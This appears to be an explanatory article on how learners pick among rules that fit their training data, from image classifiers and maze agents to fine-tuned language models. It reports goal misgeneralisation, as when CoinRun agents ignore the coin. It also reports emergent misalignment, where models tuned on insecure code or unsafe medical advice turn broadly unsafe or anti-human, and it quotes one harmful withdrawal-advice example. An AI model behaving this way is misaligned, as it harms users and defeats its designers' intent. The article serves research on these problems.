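Even a learner with a good class can ask the wrong questions. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical tank classifier that can generate its own pictures and ask the user about them. The tanks are in the sunny photographs, and brightness is a very simple concept, so the classifier learns it first. It then shows the user meaningless fields of pixels at various intermediate levels of brightness. The user doesn't understand what is happening and truthfully answers "not a tank" each time, so the classifier concludes that only quite bright pictures contain tanks.

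A learner with a thousand possible brightness thresholds can halve them with each question and finish in ten, but each truthful answer makes it more certain of a rule that is wrong altogether. Asking about a blank picture as bright as the tank photographs would expose the mistake. The learner has no reason to ask, because every threshold on its list labels that picture "yes".

Adding a rule about tanks to the class would fix this example, because the two kinds of rule disagree about the blank picture. But a class broad enough to include everything people might care about will also include many things they don't. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers have lost interest long before it asks whether happy-looking humans need to have brains. The KWIK limit does not help, because it restricts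 the number of questions the learner asks but not their order. If the examples leave 10,000 features untested and the learner asks about them in random order, it will ask an average of about 5,000 questions before it reaches the one about brains.

The learner therefore needs some idea of which ambiguities people would consider important. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a handful of examples. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what a person would say if shown two ways to classify a new image. On this view, the system can find good questions and lacks only the motivation. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot assume it has already solved that problem.

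The reply is fair for a system that learns about people from scratch. It has less force for a system built on a language model, which has already learned a lot about people's concerns from text before anyone asks it to classify tanks. It could probably rank a question about brains above one about wind. But that ranking would also be an inductive bias, and the system's operators would never hear about the ambiguities it ranked last.

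The Arbital page also suggests blanking out the concept a learner has found and checking whether it can learn a different one from the same data. Yunis did something similar in experiments in 2026, removing the digit detectors from a network until it started using the photographs instead.

### A committee of identical networks

A neural network has one set of weights, so it has no list of hypotheses to compare. An obvious substitute is to train several networks on the same data and ask a person about any input on which they disagree. This works only if the networks disagree where the data are ambiguous.

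Classifiers trained on the same data sometimes generalise very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned an early language model called BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. Researchers call such choices the random seed.

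McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences designed to reveal whether they relied on a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence often implies another made from the same words, so a network could ignore grammar and just look for overlapping words. That rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would get half of the new test right.

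| Test | Lowest of 100 networks | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences from the training source | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The networks are practically interchangeable on the held-out test, where any two of them agree on 93.1 per cent of the labels. But their results on the swapped sentences show that some have learned a good deal about word order and others nothing, a difference nobody could have found with the held-out test.

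*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between seeds from the luck of a particular test set, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another sentence task. For the smaller BERT, the kind that McCoy and colleagues used, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. (For the larger BERT, most of the spread was real, 2.08 points out of 2.24.) The smaller BERT's best 15 per cent of runs, as ranked on the validation data, beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points. Test-set luck of this size is far too small to explain scores that run from 0 to 66 per cent.

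*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the 100 networks, the ones that use grammar and the ones that match words lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights in which a network can move without its loss rising much. So the two kinds of network seem to have learned different rules, rather than the same rule with different degrees of success.

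D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same pattern in many kinds of system. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on a held-out test. They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection, varying both the seed and how they set the new starting weights. They tested all the copies on damaged ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

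| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among copies of ResNet-50 is more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicts how it will do on damaged ones. The differences on ObjectNet are smaller, but D'Amour and colleagues checked that they were larger than expected if the errors fell on the copies at random. These results are less dramatic than the sentence results. No copy of ResNet-50 was good at pixelated pictures, though some were less bad than others.

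They also examined ten copies of each of two medical systems. Copies of an eye-disease classifier varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images did not explain this. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weak. Accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types, but only one of the four types tested gave a result that chance would not easily produce. They call that analysis exploratory.

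### Mistakes that all the copies share

A designer could catch some of these problems by using all 100 BERTs as a committee and accepting only unanimous answers. The committee would answer for at most 72 per cent of the held-out sentences, and at most 7.5 per cent of its answers would be wrong, compared with about 16 per cent for one network. It would also query most of the swapped sentences, because the networks disagree so much about them.

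On the passives, however, an average of 99 of the 100 networks give the same wrong answer. A committee that answered even when a couple of networks disagreed would get most of the passives wrong without asking. The photographs have the same problem. Two copies of BiT give the same label to about 75 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, yet each labels only 52 per cent of them correctly. Both copies must therefore give the same wrong label to at least 23 per cent of the pictures. The figure for ResNet-50 is almost identical.

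Training copies of a network with different random seeds samples from the rules that kind of network tends to learn. A rule it hardly ever learns is unlikely to appear, even if the designer trains many copies. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and photographs are an extreme case, because they all relied on the digit.

D'Amour and colleagues describe another case in which copies of a classifier will agree. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that they think is cancerous, and a classifier can learn to use the ink. The doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the ink carries extra information about the label, and a classifier that ignores it will do worse on a held-out test from the same hospitals. Because the unintended rule predicts the labels better than the intended one, training favours it in every copy. D'Amour and colleagues call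 this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification.

### Networks trained to disagree

If ordinary copies are too alike, the designer can train for disagreement directly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method for this called DivDis. It needs labelled examples from the training source and unlabelled examples from the place where the system will run. The network has a common body and several "heads", each a separate classifier. All the heads must fit the labelled examples, but they should give unrelated answers on the unlabelled ones.

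Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term is the usual loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The designer sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to weight the second and third terms.

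It might seem simpler to reward the heads for giving different labels, but then a head could copy another one and reverse all its answers. Suppose the unlabelled data are joined pictures in which digits and photographs occur in all four combinations equally often:

| Pair of heads | Pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both go by the digit | 0% | 1 bit |
| One goes by the digit, the other always says the opposite | 100% | 1 bit |
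| One goes by the digit, the other by the photograph | 50% | 0 bits |

A reward for disagreement would favour the second pair, whose heads both use the same feature, whereas a preference for low mutual information favours the third. Mutual information would be just as low if one head gave every unlabelled picture the same label, because a constant label carries no information about the other head's labels. The third term of the sum prevents this by penalising a head whose mix of labels is far from the mix the designer expects.

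After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree about them. A person labels the top few, and the designer keeps the head that got the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, though one label was enough for the digits and photographs. The designer can also choose a head without labels from the new source, by using software that highlights the part of a picture that influences each head. For the digits and photographs, it would show that one head relies on the digit and the other on the photograph.

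On the digits and photographs, DivDis got more than 75 per cent of the labels right when the photograph was the intended feature, while earlier methods did no better than chance. DivDis was still much less accurate than GoogLeNet was when given only the photographs.

Lee and colleagues also used pictures of birds, where every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird on land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8. When they used a person's labels to choose the better network from the ordinary ensemble, the score rose only to 36.0, so the labels help little unless the networks already differ in a useful way. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which also tries to make an ensemble's members differ, scored 33.4 in Lee and colleagues'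 implementation. The comparison with the ordinary ensemble somewhat favours DivDis, because DivDis had also seen unlabelled pictures of birds on the wrong background.

A test on tumour images from a hospital outside the training data is fairer in that respect, since the competing methods also used unlabelled images. DivDis scored 90.4 per cent and the best of the others scored 86.7. On celebrity faces, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0 per cent, while a rival method, JTT, reached 81.1. But JTT needed a validation set with the spurious feature marked on every picture, and without those marks it fell to 40.6. So DivDis looks most useful to designers who don't know what the spurious feature is, which is the situation Soares was worried about.

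The designer chooses the number of heads in advance, and if there are only two, neither may learn the intended rule. Training also pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers, but the features people care about may be correlated in the real world. If nine in ten of the unlabelled pictures still had the usual pairing of digit and photograph, the answers of a digit head and a photograph head would have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, and the penalty would discourage the pair of heads the designer needs.

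The most serious limit is that the unlabelled data must include inputs on which the rules disagree, such as birds on the wrong background. Yunis's method does without such data, but it hardly improved on ordinary ensembles in his tests on larger image networks. A hospital about to install a tumour classifier can easily collect unlabelled pictures, because the patients are already there. But the unlabelled data for Hibbard's smile detector would have had to include molecular smiley faces before any machine could make them.

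## Maze agents: which goal is learned when several earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, the method Hibbard wanted to use, a system called an agent is trained with rewards instead of labels. It observes its surroundings and takes one action after another until the episode ends. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, much like a classifier whose labels are actions. As with classifiers, several policies can earn the maximum reward in training and still act differently elsewhere.

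People often describe policies by their goals. If an agent has learned to fetch a mug from a kitchen where the mug is the only red thing, "fetch the mug" and "fetch the red thing" describe its behaviour equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

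Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, a bot that knew the order was present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of capability. When they swapped the bot for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around obstacles and collected repeated penalties. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made its score worse.

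The definition requires only that some goal describes the agent's behaviour well, whether or not the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this precise by comparing how probable a path is for something that seeks a goal and for something that follows fixed reflexes. In a small grid, a policy that headed for the goal's former location was classed as goal-seeking with a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere.

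### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration, from the same work, uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

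"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in all 100,000 training levels, so more levels of that kind would not have helped. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the coin had little effect on the agent's behaviour. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

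"Get to the end" could mean several things. Langosco and colleagues tested two of them, "move right" and "go to the wall", by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent carried on through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

The agent also has a critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts share most of their network and were trained on the same episodes, yet they learned different unintended rules. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases.

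Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This corresponds to labelling the input 100 in the eight-input example. A maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner needed a larger change to training. When the team scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

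Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose the goal. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. The person chose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but that claim is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary, they tested it on one game, and they give no score for an agent trained with random coins from the start. Like DivDis, the method needs experience of situations where the hypotheses imply different rewards.

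### Yellow gems and red lines

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This suggests that such agents respond more to colour than to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that whether agents preferred a gem or a line depended partly on the line's colour. Shrinking the images given to the agents had made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

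The explanation is that computers store each pixel's colour as a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red values or its green values, and either works perfectly in training. An agent that uses only the red values can't see a green line on a black background, so it goes for the gem. An agent that uses the green values can see both objects, and in those values the line looks exactly like the yellow one it learned to find. Which values an agent used varied with the seed. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

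They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one fully competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained 100 agents would have had about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one like it.

### 108 agents and 276 choices

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) set out to predict an agent's choices from its training history. Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each cell has a one in five chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a picture and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. Episodes also end after 200 steps. Each episode uses a new maze, so memorising a route does not help.

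The goal object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which with the original twelve makes 108.

Brown and Young put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Nobody had decided whether a red cross should matter for its colour or its shape, so no choice in these tests is a mistake.

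Nothing in training bears on these choices, so they could have been erratic. To test whether they were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. Under this assumption, if an agent picks A three times as often as B, and B twice as often as C, it should pick A six times as often as C. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. That average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 that trained on other pipelines, most of them with a second, worthless object in the maze.

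So the agents' choices are largely consistent, but the tests cannot show whether an agent prefers an object or just notices it more easily. An agent that found crosses easier to see than rings would also choose consistently. Black objects, which are the same colour as the walls, had the lowest scores on average.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. For example, the agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

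Brown and Young link their agents' tendency to follow shape to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image network they used. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent seemed to follow colour. The type of network therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the red and green values suggest that how the objects are drawn matters too. As with the simplicity bias of image classifiers, the agent learns to follow the feature that its network can most easily use in these pictures.

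### What the first stage leaves behind

Agents trained in two stages kept pursuing their first-stage goals after the second stage. One agent, trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses, still went for blue objects and for diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so it did nothing to discourage the agent from pursuing them. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared each with agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape.

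The result is different when the two goals share a feature. An agent that learned to reach red diamonds and then red crosses preferred red more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. Heading for anything red already earned most of the reward, so learning the shape added little. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed.

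The order of the two stages matters when the goals share a feature. Crosses often scored much lower when they belonged to the second goal than when they belonged to the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. Their network has 4.8 million weights. The method replaces them with ten numbers, the latent variables, to match the four colours and six shapes, and simulates training on those ten numbers alone. The value of an object is

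$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

Here $w$ is the list of latent variables, and $\phi$ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The table $S$, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. If objects $a$ and $b$ are both in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

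$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training, the method changes $w$ in small steps that make reaching the goal more probable. It also adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, with weight $\tau$, because the goal's value would otherwise grow without limit. With only the goal in the maze, the value stops growing at $1/\tau$. A second stage starts from the latent variables that the first produced.

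A simplified version shows why order matters. Suppose that every value starts at zero, that all features gain value equally fast without affecting one another, and that the goal's value stops growing at 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
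| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so red and cross each gain half of the remaining 1. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value. If the goals have no feature in common, as in the second row, the order of the stages doesn't affect the result.

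Brown and Young point out that this is close to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. In that model, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

The real table $S$ treats features unequally. With the fitted numbers, starting from zero, the shape gets about 67 per cent of the value of a red cross but only 44 per cent of that of a red diamond. That matches the exception among the single-stage agents.

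Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to the agents' choices: 55 entries in $S$, the weight $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. They then predicted the choices of agents from training pipelines they had left out of the fit. The loss below measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones.

| Method | Pipelines held out at random | Two-stage agents, fitted on one-stage agents | Mazes with a worthless object, fitted on mazes without |
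|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's loss is 0.151 on the pipelines it was fitted to, and it predicts unseen pipelines almost as well. Even fitting the value of every feature separately to each agent's observed choices only reduces the loss to 0.125. On the fitted data, the method identified the more popular object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

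In the second row, a version that treats both stages as if they happened together does nearly as well, and on pipelines held out at random the difference is smaller than the margin of error. What an agent has trained on at any point matters a good deal, but the order matters less, except for goals that share a feature.

### What a toy maze can show

In a maze with ten features, an experimenter can list every object, build every pair and train an agent on every goal, and so can test a theory of how goals form more thoroughly than anyone can with a large model. An earlier goal survives later training if nothing in that training counts against it, and this finding does not obviously depend on the maze. It is also relevant to language models, because developers train them in several stages and sometimes find that fine-tuning changes behaviour well beyond the examples used.

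Other findings are much less likely to carry over. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one or two stages, with only one agent per training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent learns, so a result for a single agent, such as the one trained on red diamonds, might not recur in a rerun. Brown and Young reply that having many similar pipelines serves much the same purpose as extra seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents but not for individual cases.

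The prediction method also needs to start from the right list of features. Brown and Young drew the objects themselves, so they knew that only colour and shape varied. That list would not have included the red and green values that mattered for the yellow gem. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot describe an agent that pursues red crosses but not red things or crosses in general.

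### Training for the worst case

A designer who cannot predict which goal an agent will learn might still be able to change the training so that only the intended goal does well. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough. But training can include situations where two goals lead to different actions, and these can still have too little influence on which goal the agent learns.

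In one of Shah, Varma and colleagues' examples, an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, even though its training rewards had contained enough information to show that apples earned reward and shields did not. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, did not make this mistake.

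In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how rare telling levels can be before training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal. A level is telling if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still fall well short of the best possible reward for the intended one. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward over the training levels but never reaches it exactly. Suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of that average, rewards per level lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are telling. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each telling one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training may stop at that policy.

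For example, if only 1 per cent of training levels distinguish between the goals, pursuing the wrong one lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training to within 0.02 of the best average reward therefore can't rule out a policy that does so. If 90 per cent of levels in deployment distinguish between the goals, and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of them, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that training permits this policy. Whether the agent learns it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

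Their remedy is to train against the worst case, measured by regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the best reward any policy could expect there minus the reward that $\pi$ expects:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary, which is a second program, chooses levels where the agent's regret is as large as possible, and the agent trains to make that regret as small as possible. This is called minimax regret. Consider a mouse that has learned to run to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there:

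| Level | Best possible reward | Reward for running to the corner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary will keep choosing the second level, however rare it is, until the mouse goes for the cheese. An adversary that minimised reward instead might choose the third level, where there is nothing to learn.

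Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind rules out the unintended goal. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use. In the example above, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the loss in use would be at most 0.02 instead of over 0.45.

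Real training only approximates this, so they tested it in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests and could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary training led to the unintended goal until the intended and unintended goals earned different rewards in about 10 per cent of levels in the first and third worlds, and about 1 per cent in the second. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply generally.

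With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method the researchers tried succeeded when 1 per cent of levels distinguished between the goals. The most flexible method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small random edits to them. When the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level, it worked well in all three worlds even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished between the goals. With no such levels, it worked only if its edits could create some.

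The best possible reward on a level is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it, for instance from the highest reward the agent has earned there. In the keys-and-chests task, the levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned had few chests, so the agent seldom did well on them by chance. The estimate of the best reward was therefore too low, the regret looked small, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

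The designer has to supply a good estimate of regret, a space of levels (usually in a simulator) that includes some where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct on those levels. The designer does not have to know what the unintended goal is or which levels these are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just such unusual cases.

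In a maze, the reward is correct everywhere because a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Hibbard's plan had no such check. If his detector mistook molecular smiley faces for happy people, an agent that didn't make them would appear to have enormous regret, and the adversary would train it on those situations until it made them.

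## Language models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on health questions, each paired with dangerous advice. One answer tells a heavy methamphetamine user that withdrawal is often mild and that professional support isn't necessary. The rules "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice" both fit every example. They lead to different answers when someone asks how to learn skateboarding tricks, but the training data contain no questions outside health.

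Most of the model's inductive bias comes from pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, and usually also from further training as a helpful assistant. In text written by people, someone who is reckless about a stranger's health is probably reckless about other things, so a general concept of a reckless adviser helps a model predict text. Fine-tuning can fit the medical answers by making that adviser the usual speaker. Restricting the change to medicine would require an extra condition that isn't needed to fit the data. In Marty and colleagues' terms, pretraining has shortened the description of the broad rule.

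That account is plausible but unproven, though models do often generalise broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and the models also became more likely to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

### Two rates on a straight line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then asked each model about medicine, extreme sports, cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and they calculated the share of unsafe answers for each subject. They repeated this with many training settings. The learning rate,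 which sets the size of each training step, ranged over six orders of magnitude, so some runs barely changed the model and others made almost all of its medical answers unsafe.

If the models had learned "give unsafe medical advice", the rate for home repairs would have stayed near its starting level however bad the medical answers became. If they had learned "give unsafe advice", the two rates should have risen together and stayed roughly equal. What happened was in between, and surprisingly regular. After a probit transform, the two rates lie close to a straight line:

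$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate for the subject used in training, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the rate for another subject. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about 2 for 98 per cent. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, where rates would otherwise bunch up near 0 or 100 per cent.

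For medicine and home repairs, the slope $\beta$ was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers judged the answers. Take a slope of 0.6 and an invented intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5:

| Unsafe medical answers | After the transform | −0.5 + 0.6 × that | Unsafe answers on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

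So a developer who knew the line and found that 84 per cent of the medical answers were unsafe could predict, without asking any home-repair questions, that about 54 per cent of the home-repair answers would be unsafe.

For each pair of subjects, one line fitted the runs of all five models fairly well. Its R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.97 for medicine and home repairs and at least 0.9 for all ten pairs of subjects in the tests on unsafe advice. The very wide range of learning rates explains some of this fit, because almost any two measures that both increase with training will look closely related if some runs barely train the model. Even so, each model could have followed its own line, and instead they roughly shared one. Falcon Mamba has a different architecture from the other four, so architecture is unlikely to explain what the models have in common. Their pretraining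 on large amounts of human text is a more likely explanation, though Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the pretraining to check.

A stricter test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. On this test, an R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than using the fifth model's own average. The median R² over fifty predictions was 0.67, and seven were below zero. One of the poorly predicted cases was OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. Its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer with a new model can therefore get a rough forecast from other people's models, but would be unwise to rely on it.

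The forecast also covers only subjects that somebody has already tested, because each pair of subjects has its own line. The rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 547,156 answers, their own judge classified 25.4 per cent as unsafe, while the stricter scoring that Betley and colleagues had used classified 4.3 per cent as unsafe. The relation between the two subjects looked much the same either way, so the regularity seems sound even if the absolute rates are hard to interpret.

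### Which training choices change the slope

Two common restraints on training did little to preserve the medical behaviour while removing the rest. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. In the larger Qwen model, neither changed the slope for any subject by more than 0.13. Such settings mostly moved a model along the line, so unsafe advice about home repairs decreased only when unsafe medical advice did too.

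Which part of the model the researchers trained mattered more. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and these models had 28 to 64. The slope for medicine and home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training only the last three layers gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

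With the invented intercept of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 98 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 78 per cent of the time if only its first layers had changed, and 59 per cent if only its last layers had. If 16 per cent of its medical answers were unsafe, the figures would be 13 per cent for the first layers and 19 per cent for the last. The shallower slope for the last layers therefore reduces unsafe advice on home repairs only once the model has learned the behaviour well, and Mukherjee and colleagues limit their claim in the same way.

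They do not know why depth matters. One guess is that training spreads a trait in the same layers where the trait is easiest to switch on. They tested this on an untouched model by adding a fixed vector, chosen to push the model towards unsafe answers, to the numbers passing through one layer. The vector worked best in the middle layers, and the spread to other subjects showed no trend with depth.

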